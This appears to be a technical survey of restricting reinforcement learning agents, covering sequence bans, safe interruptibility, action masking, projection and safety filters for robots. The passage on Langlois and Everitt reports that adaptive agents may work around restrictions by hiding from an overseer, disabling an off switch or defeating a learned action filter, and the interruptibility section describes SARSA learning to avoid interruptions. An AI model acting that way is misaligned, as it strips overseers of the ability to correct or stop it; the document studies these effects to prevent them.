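1. The environment is an automaton in which every action has exactly one outcome in every state. Each episode starts in the same state $s_0$ and ends at a goal.
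2. The behaviour policy gives every available action a positive probability, as epsilon-greedy exploration does.
3. The rule is a set $L$ of permitted action sequences. If a sequence is in $L$, so are all its beginnings.
4. After the robot has performed the sequence $l$, the supervisor permits action $a$ only if the longer sequence $la$ is also in $L$. The behaviour policy chooses among the permitted actions.

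The rule covers the environment if, for every non-goal state $s$ and every action $a$, there is a sequence $l$ such that:

$$l \in L, \qquad \delta(s_0, l) = s, \qquad la \in L$$

Here $\delta(s_0, l)$ is the state that the robot reaches from $s_0$ by performing $l$. One suitable sequence per pair is enough, even if other permitted sequences lead to the same state and leave $a$ blocked.

Chen's main theorem is that a supervisor that exactly enforces the rule preserves optimality if and only if the rule covers the environment. If a suitable sequence exists, the robot has a positive probability of performing it, because that probability is a product of positive numbers. If no such sequence exists, the supervisor blocks the action every time the robot reaches that state.

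In this theorem, "preserves optimality" means only that every pair keeps a positive probability of being visited. Chen relies on the standard convergence conditions for the rest, so the program still needs a suitable update rule and step sizes.

#### Checking a rule on product states

A program can check coverage before training. It combines the automaton for the rule with the map of the environment and finds every product state the robot can reach. For each square, it pools the actions permitted in any of that square's memory states. If every non-goal square's pool contains all four actions, the rule covers the grid.

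Chen proves only that a full pool is sufficient. It is also necessary, because a permitted sequence that reaches square $s$ and continues with $a$ must pass through a product state for $s$ in which $a$ is allowed.

Chen works through two rules on the grid, with the start at square 0 and the goal at square 15. The no-repeat rule forbids two right moves in a row. The down-first rule allows a right move only immediately after a move down. For square 1, the check gives:

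| Rule | Last move | Can the robot be in square 1? | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-repeat | right | yes, from square 0 | up, down, left |
| No-repeat | any other | yes, for example up from square 5 | up, right, down, left |
| Down-first | down | no | – |
| Down-first | any other | yes, up from square 5 | up, down, left |

Under the no-repeat rule, the pool for square 1 is complete, because the robot can reach the square by driving down, right and up, and then move right. On this grid it can also drive right, bump into the border by moving up, and move right again, because the bump counts as a different move. Every other square outside the left-hand column has an entrance that leaves "right" available, and the robot can't enter the left-hand column by moving right, so the rule covers the grid.

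The down-first rule makes four of the 60 state-action pairs unreachable. The robot cannot enter the top row by moving down, because there is nothing above it, so the supervisor blocks "right" in squares 0, 1, 2 and 3 on every visit.

Four missing pairs do not necessarily lead to a worse policy. The route down, right, down, right, down, right obeys the down-first rule and is one of the 20 shortest routes to square 15. But without coverage, the result depends on the starting estimates for the missing pairs. If every move gives a reward of −1 and all estimates start at 0, the four untested estimates are still 0 after training and all the others are negative. If the operators then remove the supervisor and turn off learning, the robot moves right along the top row to square 3 and pushes against the border forever. With very low starting estimates, it would take the six-move route instead.

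### The limits of the coverage theorem

Coverage guarantees that the robot can visit each pair, but not that it will do so often. To try "right" in square 1 under the no-repeat rule, the robot needs at least three moves, such as right, up and right. If an epsilon-greedy robot with $\epsilon = 0.1$ rates all three moves low, the sequence is guaranteed only a probability of at least $0.025^3$, or one in 64,000 episodes. Each additional low-rated move in the required sequence makes the wait 40 times longer. If $\epsilon$ also shrinks during training, the robot may visit the pair only finitely many times, even if the probability of a visit is positive in every episode.

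A rule that covers the grid can still halt learning. Suppose that once the robot has moved left twice in a row, it may only move left. This rule covers the grid because the robot can reach every square by moving right and down, and can then choose any action. But an exploring robot eventually moves left twice in a row, after which it drives to the left-hand border and pushes against it forever. The episode never ends, so the robot has no later episodes in which to visit the remaining pairs. A designer can prevent this by limiting episode length.

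The formal definition also wrongly counts sequences that continue past the goal, where an episode ends. This makes no difference for the two grid rules, but in a corridor with the goal in the middle, the squares beyond the goal would count as reachable even though no episode reaches them. A program that performs the check should therefore end every sequence at the goal.

Chen's main reservation is that the coverage check, unlike the supervisor, needs a known, deterministic environment. Anyone who has a map of that environment and knows the rewards could compute the best policy directly, so having a robot learn it may seem pointless. Chen replies that the learner and the person who sets the rule may know different things. For example, a teacher with a complete map may want to restrict a student's choices and check beforehand that the student can still find the best policy.

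Chen suggests extending the method to slippery floors with probabilistic automata. The coverage check would probably need only a list of each action's possible outcomes, since it only tests whether the robot can reach a pair. The supervisor must also be able to block every action, so Chen leaves out the uncontrollable events discussed earlier. The paper contains no learning experiment, so the two grid cases show which pairs remain reachable but not how many episodes a robot needs under either rule.

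### Three moves or five

When the goal is square 15, the no-repeat rule doesn't lengthen the robot's shortest route, because the robot can alternate between right and down. When the goal is square 3, the shortest route takes three moves without the rule and five with it (for example right, down, right, up, right), as in the earlier example in the bottom row. The robot can still reach every square under the rule, but the five-move route is optimal only among routes that obey it.

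Which answer the robot learns depends on its table and its learning target. Chen keeps one table for positions and does not change the update rule, so the Q-learning target takes the maximum over all four actions, including one that the supervisor is about to block. With a reward of −1 per move and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate for moving right from square 0 approaches −2.71, the value of the three-move route. The robot never drives this route during training, but it learns about each of the three moves on separate occasions, and the updates combine what it learns.

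Coverage prevents the error that an unmasked maximum caused under a fixed mask, since the robot eventually corrects every estimate.

Raman and colleagues describe learning on product states with a masked target. A robot that learns this way values the same move at −4.10, which is the value of the five-move route. For this rule, a table indexed by position alone would also reach −4.10 if the program masked the target, because the next restriction depends only on the move the robot has just made. A rule that also depends on earlier moves would generally need the larger table of product states.

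When the operators remove the supervisor, the robot with Chen's table takes the three-move route, which breaks the old rule twice. If the supervisor stays, the robot can get stuck in a loop with the same table. Suppose bumping into the border adds a penalty of 1. The robot moves right from square 0 to square 1, where the supervisor blocks another right move. In the table, "down" and "left" both have a value of −3.44, and "up", which hits the border, has a value of −3.71. If the robot breaks the tie by choosing "left", it returns to square 0, moves right again and repeats this forever. Oh and colleagues mention reports of similar oscillations in control systems, where a policy that takes no account of its filter keeps proposing actions that the filter overrides. On product states, the estimates there are −3.44 for "down" and −4.69 for "left", so there is no tie and the robot reaches the goal.

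### Learning while somebody interrupts

A human operator who briefly takes control also changes which actions the agent performs. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to keep such interventions from distorting what the agent learns. In the paper's example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and an operator then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. If the learning rule counts these shutdowns as part of the task, carrying in a box earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside even though its designers consider the boxes outside more important.

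The proposed solution is to model an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the environment. Let $I(s)$ be the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ the policy that the robot follows when interrupted, and $\theta$ an upper limit on how often interruptions take effect. The robot's behaviour is then:

$$\pi_b(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\, \pi_{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta I(s))\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

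An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its own policy $\pi$ still approaches the policy that would be best for the task without them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this as learning a policy that would gather rewards optimally if nobody interrupted the agent again.

#### Q-learning and SARSA

Q-learning has this property under suitable conditions, and SARSA doesn't. The two methods differ only in how they value the next state:

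| Method | Learning target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a)$ |
| SARSA | $r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$ |

During an interruption, SARSA's target uses the next action the operator chooses, so a poor outcome lowers the value of every action that leads to the interruption. Q-learning's target doesn't depend on the operator's choice.

Orseau and Armstrong demonstrate this with a task of two states and $\gamma = 0.5$. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, a also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 2 and always taking b is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time in the second state, always trying to take a is worth at most 1.75. SARSA then learns to take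 b, which keeps the agent out of the state where interruptions happen. Q-learning still values a at 2 in the first state and b at 1.9, so it keeps choosing a.

Orseau and Armstrong repair SARSA with a small change. When an interruption occurs, the program samples the next action in the target from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the agent was forced to take. They prove that this version, Safe SARSA, is safely interruptible, but leave open whether all algorithms are as easy to repair. They name methods that search directly for a policy as a doubtful case. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a test in which an agent can press a button to avoid being switched off. It lists Q-learning as indifferent to interruptions, and SARSA and policy gradient methods as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

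#### Why the interruptions need gaps

An operator who always interrupts the robot in the same place creates a fixed mask, and Q-learning then loses its guarantee for the actions that the robot never gets to try. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep $\theta$ below 1 and let it approach 1 slowly. One schedule that works uses the number of visits $n$ to the state:

$$\epsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}$$

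Here $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. Suppose both are 1 and the robot has four actions. In a state that always calls for an interruption, the robot tries a given low-rated action at visit $n$ with a probability of at least $1/(4n)$. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the robot tries the action infinitely often. But the sum grows so slowly that this bound guarantees only two or three tries on average in the first 10,000 visits.

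If the action is dangerous, the robot makes each of those tries without protection. Safe interruptibility keeps the operator's interruptions from biasing the policy, but it does not give the robot a harmless way to learn what the operator was protecting it from. A sequence ban that covers the environment does not require unprotected tries, because the robot can try the same action after arriving by another route.

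#### Which methods ignore a restriction

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis from interruptions to any process that changes an agent's actions, including masks, filters, exploration noise and damaged motors. They distinguish between the agent's learned policy and the actions it performs, and ask which of the two a learning method optimises.

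They conclude that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether it adapts to the restriction. Safe SARSA draws the next action in its target from the current policy, as an on-policy method does, yet it ignores the restriction just as Q-learning does. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, fully adapt to it. Ordinary SARSA's solution must meet two conditions, and it may be impossible to meet both once actions are modified.

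A method that adapts may learn to work around the restriction. Langlois and Everitt describe two ways an agent can do this. It can move to states where the restriction is weaker, for example by hiding from an overseer or disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy so that it doesn't trigger the restriction. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

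Ignoring the restriction has a drawback too. If a motor fails and the robot can no longer turn left, a method that ignores changes to its actions still plans as though left turns worked. It also gives the robot no incentive to avoid places where such damage might happen. Designers therefore have to decide which changes the agent should ignore and which it should learn to avoid.

### What the agent knows about the danger

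Even an agent that finds the unconstrained optimum may have learned nothing about the danger behind the ban. In Chen's wheeled-robot example, the rule protects a faulty motor drive. A model that contains only positions cannot represent this fault, because a second turn changes the position in the same way whether or not it strains the drive. The policy is therefore optimal only for a robot in good repair. If the operators remove the supervisor before the fault is repaired, the robot may choose the sequence they were trying to prevent.

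Adding the fault to the model doesn't solve the problem. The outcome of a right turn would then depend on the previous action, so the state would have to include that action. A right turn after a right turn would become its own state-action pair, and the supervisor would block it on every visit. The sequence ban would become a fixed mask, and the robot would no longer try every state-action pair. The robot can therefore learn everything it needs under a sequence ban only if the banned sequence has no special consequences in the task.

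When a filter or operator replaces an action, the agent's knowledge also depends on what the program records:

| Record and learning target | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Executed action, with the maximum over all next actions | The best policy without the restriction, if it still tries every pair |
| Executed action, with the next action performed | The value of acting under the restriction |
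| Rejected action, with the result of its replacement | A policy that may depend on the restriction |

Oh and colleagues' filtered task corresponds to the last row, so their guarantee requires the filter to stay on. Langlois and Everitt warn about the same dependence, using the example of a car that a supervisor keeps on the road only during training. If the car's policy has come to rely on the corrections, the car drives off the road when they end.

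A block by itself teaches the agent nothing about the harm it prevents, so a clean safety record during training is weak evidence of how the agent would behave without the restriction. In a mild example, Huang and Ontañón's agents made invalid choices once their mask was removed.

### Banning moves that lead nowhere new

Some bans are meant to make a robot explore more widely rather than to keep it safe. A robot that explores at random often undoes its last move. Chen gives a rule that forbids moving down directly after moving up, and moving left directly after moving right, which stops the robot from oscillating between two neighbouring squares.

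This rule covers the 16-square grid. The robot can enter any square below the top row by moving down, which leaves all four actions available. In squares 1, 2 and 3, it can move down if it arrived by moving right, and it can move left if it arrived by moving up. Learning can therefore still converge to the unconstrained optimum. However, adding a second mask that blocks moves into walls could leave the robot with no permitted action in a dead end, as in the narrow corridor described earlier.

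Johnstone, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences*, go beyond banning reversals. The designer lists pairs of action sequences that have the same effect, such as "left, right" and "right, left", or "left, right" and doing nothing. Their method, EASEE, then works as follows:

1. It lists the action sequences up to a chosen length, called the depth, and merges those that lead to the same place.
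2. It removes moves that lead back to a place already on the way.
3. It calculates action probabilities that spread the robot as evenly as possible over the remaining places.

If $p_t$ is the distribution over places after $t$ moves and $H$ is its entropy, the program maximises the average over a depth of $d$:

$$\frac{1}{d} \sum_{t=1}^{d} H(p_t)$$

This is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can solve it before training begins. A robot in the middle of a large grid shows why the third step helps. In two moves, it can reach four squares straight ahead in some direction, four diagonal squares, or its starting square. The probabilities are:

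| Exploration | Back at the start | Each straight square | Each diagonal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Random, with reversals banned | 0% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Balanced | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A robot that is banned from reversing still reaches the diagonal squares more often, because two sequences lead to each of them. The balanced robot corrects for this by going straight ahead half the time, left a quarter of the time and right a quarter of the time.

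EASEE replaces only the random moves in epsilon-greedy exploration. The robot may still reverse when it takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the method restricts exploration but doesn't forbid any action sequence in the final policy.

#### Measured gains

Johnstone and colleagues first measured exploration without any task. The agent started in the middle of a 100×100 grid and explored for 100 steps per episode. With a depth of 6, over 100 episodes, the gains over uniformly random exploration depended on how much the designer had specified:

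| Information supplied | Distinct squares visited |
|---|---|
| Left and right can swap places in a sequence | 10% more |
| So can up and down | 60% more |
| Opposite moves also cancel out | about three times as many |

With a depth of 4, the agent visited more distinct squares in 100 episodes than a uniformly random agent did in 1,000.

The method also helped agents that were learning a task. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in the next room. The designers specified that opposite turns cancel out, that two left turns equal two right turns, and that repeating "pick up" or "open" changes nothing. With this information and a depth of 6, Q-learning performed better than with ordinary random exploration. A deep Q-network also improved in Catcher, a game where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball.

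The gains were much smaller in two Atari games. Over ten random seeds, performance improved slightly in Boxing and marginally in Carnival, a shooting game. Johnstone and colleagues offer two explanations. In Carnival, the designers could specify only one equivalence, that the order of left and right doesn't matter, so the balanced exploration hardly differed from random exploration. The equivalences were also only approximate. For instance, a move left may have no effect at the edge of the screen, so "left, right" ends in a different place from "right, left".

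Chen's grid has the same exception at every border. From square 0, "left, right" ends in square 1 because the border blocks the move left, while "right, left" ends back in square 0. Johnstone and colleagues expect exploration with small errors like this to be less than ideal but still better than uniform exploration. The results in Boxing and Carnival are compatible with that, but the gains are too small to show how many errors the method can tolerate.

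## Restricting continuous speed and steering commands

A wheeled robot usually takes a pair of numbers as its command instead of one of four moves, such as a speed from 0 to 1 metre per second and a turning rate from −1 to 1 radian per second. An action mask needs a finite list of actions, but these ranges contain infinitely many commands. The policy network also has no logit for each command that a program could overwrite. It typically outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and the agent draws its command from the resulting normal distributions.

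The designer can instead define a safe set, the region of the command space allowed in each state. The safe limits on speed and turning rate often depend on each other. With a pillar ahead, the robot may be able to drive safely at 0.8 metres per second if it turns sharply, but only at 0.3 if it goes straight. Separate limits on speed and turning rate would either block some safe commands or allow some unsafe ones.

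### Turning the commands back into a list

The simplest method is to allow only a few values for speed and turning rate. For example, five speeds and seven turning rates give 35 commands. A program checks each command for collisions, and a masked softmax gives zero probability to those that fail, as in several of the robot trials in the next section. The program needs only a yes-or-no test for each command, so the safe set can have any shape.

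A list of discrete commands grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Eleven values per dimension give 121 commands for a wheeled robot with speed and steering, but about 19 million for an arm with seven joints. A coarse list can also miss a safe command. If the only gap between two obstacles lies 33 to 40 degrees to the left and the robot can only choose headings in steps of 15 degrees, it hits an obstacle at both 30 and 45 degrees and never finds the gap. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues warn in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) that discretising a continuous system may keep the agent from learning an optimal policy.

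### Controllers that are safe by design

In 1993, Singh, Barto and colleagues took another approach in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*. They gave a robot two controllers, each of which avoids walls, and the robot learned only how to mix them.

Each controller follows the slope of a harmonic function, a solution of Laplace's equation over the robot's position:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial y^2} = 0$$

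On a fine mesh, this means the value at every free point is the average of its neighbours' values. No point can be lower than all its neighbours and also equal their average, so the function has no hollows where a robot heading downhill could get stuck before reaching the goal, which is the lowest point.

The two controllers differ in how the function behaves at the walls. The Dirichlet version fixes a high value there, so the downhill direction at a wall points straight away from it. The Neumann version has no slope across the wall, so the downhill direction runs alongside it. If $\pi_D$ and $\pi_N$ are the two controllers, the robot's command in state $s$ is:

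$$a = (1 - k(s))\, \pi_D(s) + k(s)\, \pi_N(s), \qquad 0 \leq k(s) \leq 1$$

The agent learns only the mixing factor $k(s)$, so its action has one dimension instead of two. At a wall, the command combines a push away from the wall with a push along it, so the command never points into the wall. The robot could still get stuck if the two pushes cancelled exactly, but a program can check for this.

This argument assumes that the robot can change its velocity at will. A robot with limited acceleration may approach a bend too fast to follow the new direction. Singh and colleagues therefore claim only a reduced risk for such robots, not a guarantee.

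Their simulated robot was a point mass with limited acceleration. It had to reach a goal as quickly as possible in two environments. One was a pair of rooms joined by a corridor, and the other was a horseshoe-shaped corridor. Each trial began at a random place. A small neural network stored the Q-values. In both environments, the learned mixture reached the goal faster than either controller alone, and its advantage was larger in the two rooms. There the robot learned to use the Neumann controller in the left room and the Dirichlet controller in the right one.

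In the two rooms, Singh and colleagues also trained a robot that chose its accelerations directly. This baseline needed more than 20,000 trials to match the performance that the mixing robot reached in 100, and it hit the walls more than 200 times. Its final solution was 6 per cent better, because it could learn routes that no mixture of the two controllers produces. The paper gives no crash count for the mixing robot, so the comparison measures the gain in learning speed but not in safety.

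The method needs a map of the walls and the goal, and it assumes that the obstacles don't move. The harmonic functions don't require a model of how the robot moves.

### Moving an unsafe command to the nearest safe one

Projection changes only unsafe commands. If $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the safe set in state $s$, the program solves:

$$\Phi(s, a) = \underset{\tilde{a} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}{\arg\min}\ \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \tilde{a} - a \rVert^2$$

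*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Safety Filter for Collision Risk Mitigation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a filter of this kind to a simulated mobile robot. PPO generates exploratory commands, and a quadratic program corrects the risky ones before the robot moves.

The correction can remove the information that the agent needs to improve. Suppose a robot faces a wall and may drive at up to 0.4 metres per second. The best speed is 0.3, and the value of driving at speed $v$ is $-100(v - 0.3)^2$. Projection then gives:

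| Proposed speed | Speed driven | Value | Slope of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.25 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |

The agent uses the slope to decide which way to change its proposal. At 0.35 the slope is negative, so the agent slows down towards 0.3. From 0.4 upwards, every proposal produces the same speed and the same value, so the slope is zero. An agent that proposes 0.7 therefore doesn't learn to propose less, although it would do better at 0.3.

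Random exploration can help if it reaches the safe set. If the agent draws its speed from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 16 per cent of its proposals fall below 0.4, so it can discover that slower is better. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it would almost never sample a speed low enough to discover this.

If the safe set limits speed but not turning rate, an agent that proposes too high a speed loses information about speed but can still learn how to steer. At a corner of the safe set, however, proposals with different speeds and turning rates all lead to the same command, so the agent may learn nothing about either.

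#### Projection in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this collapse action aliasing and compare two ways of building projection into an actor-critic method. In the first, the projection is part of the environment, so the agent proposes a command and learns from the result but receives no information about whether the projection changed it. In the second, the projection is the last layer of the policy, and the program differentiates through it.

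The best achievable value is provably the same in both designs. Every update is also identical for methods, such as Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), that use a stochastic policy and a value estimate that depends only on the state.

The designs differ for methods with a deterministic policy, such as Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3). TD3 learns the value of each command and changes the policy in the direction in which that value rises. With the projection in the environment, the value estimate should be flat beyond the boundary, as in the table. With the projection in the policy, the gradient contains an additional factor:

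$$\nabla_\theta \Phi(s, \pi_\theta(s)) = \nabla_a \Phi(s, a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)$$

In the wall example, $\nabla_a \Phi$ is 1 below 0.4 and 0 above it, so the update is zero for every unsafe proposal. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this makes aliasing worse in the second design. The zero in $\nabla_a \Phi$ is exact, whereas a learned value estimate is never perfectly flat, and its errors can leave enough slope for the agent to escape.

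A penalty can restore the missing slope. The usual choice grows with the size of the correction:

$$h(s, a) = w\, \lVert a - \Phi(s, a) \rVert^2$$

At a proposed speed of 0.7, the penalty is $0.09w$, and it shrinks as the proposal approaches 0.4. If the projection is part of the environment, the program subtracts the penalty from the reward. If the projection is part of the policy, the program can add the penalty to the policy's loss, but this only pushes the proposal as far as the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues therefore suggest training a second critic that estimates future penalties as well. This critic can push the policy into the interior of the safe set if commands at the boundary lead to more corrections later.

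#### The navigation task

One of their four test tasks was navigation. A point-shaped robot controlled its acceleration in two directions and had to find a short path to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which always stood between the start and the goal. At every step, a program computed which accelerations were safe. The average returns for different penalty weights $w$, over seven training runs with ten test episodes each, were:

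| Method | No penalty | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, projection in the environment | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −48.1 |
| TD3, projection in the policy, extra loss | −51.3 | −26.3 | −26.1 | −28.9 |
| TD3, projection in the policy, second critic | −51.3 | −31.7 | −31.0 | −42.0 |
| A2C, either design, penalty on future corrections | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −56.1 |

Without a penalty, TD3 did worse with the projection in the policy, as the theory predicts, and several of these training runs failed to converge. Adding the penalty to the loss more than made up for this. The penalty also worked better than the second critic. This fits the task, because the best safe command past an obstacle usually lies on the boundary of the safe set. The standard deviations ranged from about 14 to 23, so the smaller differences mean little.

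A2C without any penalty had the highest return of all, and adding penalties lowered it. Penalties also raised the average number of corrections from 57 to 100, although they are meant to reduce it. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task. Agents with a heavy penalty may also have stopped reaching the goal, which would leave more steps where they could need correction.

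Penalties worked better in tasks where safe behaviour and good performance coincide. In a pendulum-balancing task with A2C, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the average return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 raised it only to −156. Designers therefore have to tune the penalty weight for each task.

With a well-chosen weight, the best version with the projection in the policy matched or beat the penalised version with the projection in the environment on all four tasks. But it took about 3.6 times as long to train in the navigation task and 9 to 12 times as long for a simulated quadrotor, because the program has to differentiate through the optimisation problem at every update.

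### Mapping the whole range into the safe set

Continuous action masking changes every command, not just the unsafe ones. It shrinks the full range of commands until it fits inside the safe set, so different proposals stay different. The ray mask of Stolz and colleagues does this along straight lines from the centre $c$ of the safe set:

$$g(a) = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(a)}\,(a - c)$$

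Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)$ is the distance from the centre to the edge of the safe set in the direction of $a$, and $\lambda_{\text{full}}(a)$ is the distance to the edge of the full range. For the robot at the wall, the safe speeds run from 0 to 0.4, so the centre is 0.2. Above the centre, the two distances are 0.2 and 0.8, and the mask shrinks every difference from the centre to a quarter:

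| Proposed speed | After projection | After the ray mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.275 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.375 |

An agent that proposes 0.7 now drives at 0.325 and can learn that a slightly lower proposal is better. The mask also slows the robot when the agent proposes 0.3, which was already safe, but the agent can still reach every safe speed by changing its proposal. For example, it drives at the best speed, 0.3, when it proposes 0.6.

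The ray mask's shrinking doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it doesn't change the gradient of the log-probability. A program can therefore apply the mask outside the policy and run ordinary PPO, whereas a masked softmax has to be part of the update.

#### Two other masks

The generator mask requires the safe set to be a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre $c$ and a fixed number of vectors. Each point in the shape is the centre plus the sum of the vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. The agent chooses the factors $\beta$ and the robot performs $a = c + G\beta$, where the columns of $G$ are the vectors. The calculation is quick, but two different sets of factors can give the same command, so the gradient needs a correction. Factors sampled from a normal distribution can also fall outside the range from −1 to 1, and the program has to clip them to keep the command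 safe.

The distributional mask comes closest to the masked softmax. It sets the probability density outside the safe set to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\log \pi'(a \mid s) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \int_{\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi(\tilde{a} \mid s)\, d\tilde{a}$$

The program draws a command from this distribution by taking a random walk inside the safe set. Stolz and colleagues could not differentiate the integral for their safe sets, so they treated it as a constant. This amounts to the naive masking described earlier, which applies the mask when sampling but not when computing the gradient.

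#### The results from 2024

Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with plain PPO and with a program that replaced each unsafe command with a random safe one. In the Seeker task, a point moved around a circular obstacle to a goal. Two quadrotor tasks required the agent to hover in place, and in the last task a walking figure had a limit on the total power of its six joints. Average returns after training, over ten random seeds, were:

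| Task | Safe share of the range | PPO | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 | −14 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | – |

The masks clearly beat plain PPO, but random replacement did just as well as the masks on the quadrotors. Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on the first three tasks, that masks beat replacement when the safe set is not too small. The walker doesn't fit this pattern, because masks beat replacement by a very large margin there even though it had the smallest share of safe actions.

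Plain PPO failed on the walker because every command above the power limit ended the episode. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, PPO scored 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05 per cent of its commands would have stayed within the limit. The experiments did not include projection, so they give no direct evidence that masking is better.

Masking also slowed training. On the Seeker task, training took roughly 15 to 36 times as long as with plain PPO, mostly because the program had to compute a new safe set at every step. The walker's safe set was fixed, and training took only 1.6 times as long with the generator mask and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so Stolz and colleagues left it out.

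### Correcting a robot arm along a ray

For a robot arm among objects on a table, nobody can easily write down which joint movements are safe. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, find a safe region by sampling. Their method needs only a simulator that can check whether the arm would collide in a given position:

1. The program takes a small box of joint positions around the current one and draws 1,024 positions from it at random. It adds a few more around the arm's current and proposed positions.
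2. It checks them all for collisions.
3. If too many collide, it cuts away the parts of the box that contain them and samples again, for at most 12 rounds.
4. It stops when a statistical test gives 99.5 per cent confidence that no more than 2 per cent of the region's volume is in collision.

The program then applies a ray mask that starts at the arm's current position instead of the centre of the region. Suppose a joint may change by at most 0.015 in one step and the region ends at 0.006 in the proposed direction. The mask multiplies the movement by 0.006 / 0.015 = 0.4, so a proposed change of 0.010 becomes 0.004. The arm keeps moving in the proposed direction but slows down near obstacles.

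Beaudin and colleagues tested the method on policies that had finished training. In simulation, an arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin and drop it into another. RAIL, the rival method, corrects commands using a simplified model of the arm. Over 200 episodes, the results were:

| | Tasks completed | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% |
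| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

(The paper's text gives 0.02 per cent for the last figure.) X-Safe changed the command in 54 per cent of the time steps and RAIL in 22.5 per cent, but many of X-Safe's changes only slowed the arm down.

On a real arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the unprotected policy touched the obstacle or the table in all 25 runs and completed the task in 52 per cent of them. With X-Safe, it had no collisions in 25 runs and completed the task in 44 per cent of them, but successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. This result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11 per cent.

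The formal guarantee limits how much of the region is unsafe, but not how often the policy chooses the unsafe part. Beaudin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to individual commands only if the policy samples uniformly from the region. A policy that steers towards an object could choose unsafe commands more often, although the measured collision rates were far below 2 per cent. The obstacles must also stay still while the program checks them.

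The policies learned without the mask, so these tests provide no evidence about how it affects exploration. Beaudin and colleagues expect training with the mask to recover some of the lost performance.

### When the safe set is empty or in several pieces

If no command is safe in a state, projection has no solution, and the ray and generator masks have no centre to start from. A robot with discretised commands then faces the deadlock described earlier. Markgraf and colleagues exclude such states from their theory. Like Stolz and colleagues, they avoid the problem for the quadrotor by using a model of the dynamics to compute a set of safe states, much like a shield's winning region.

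If no region passes the test in time, X-Safe falls back on moving the arm towards the middle of the best region found so far, usually away from the obstacles. The simulated arm did this in about 4 per cent of its time steps. When Beaudin and colleagues made the simulated arm stop instead, the share of completed tasks fell from 66 to 44 per cent, because the arm got stuck near obstacles. On the real arm, the fallback sometimes pulled the arm back as the policy pushed it forward, so it moved back and forth until the run failed.

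In navigation, the safe set commonly has several pieces, because a robot can often pass an obstacle on either side. *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) considers a drone that takes steps of fixed length and chooses only its heading. Suppose an obstacle leaves only the headings from 20 to 90 degrees to the left and from 30 to 90 degrees to the right safe. The middle of the whole range points straight at the obstacle, so the ray mask can't use it as a centre. Projection changes a proposal of 4 degrees to the right into 20 degrees to the left, and one of 6 degrees to the right into 30 degrees to the right. If the right-hand route is better, an agent that proposes 10 degrees to the left can't learn this from small changes to its proposal, because they all project to 20 degrees to the left.

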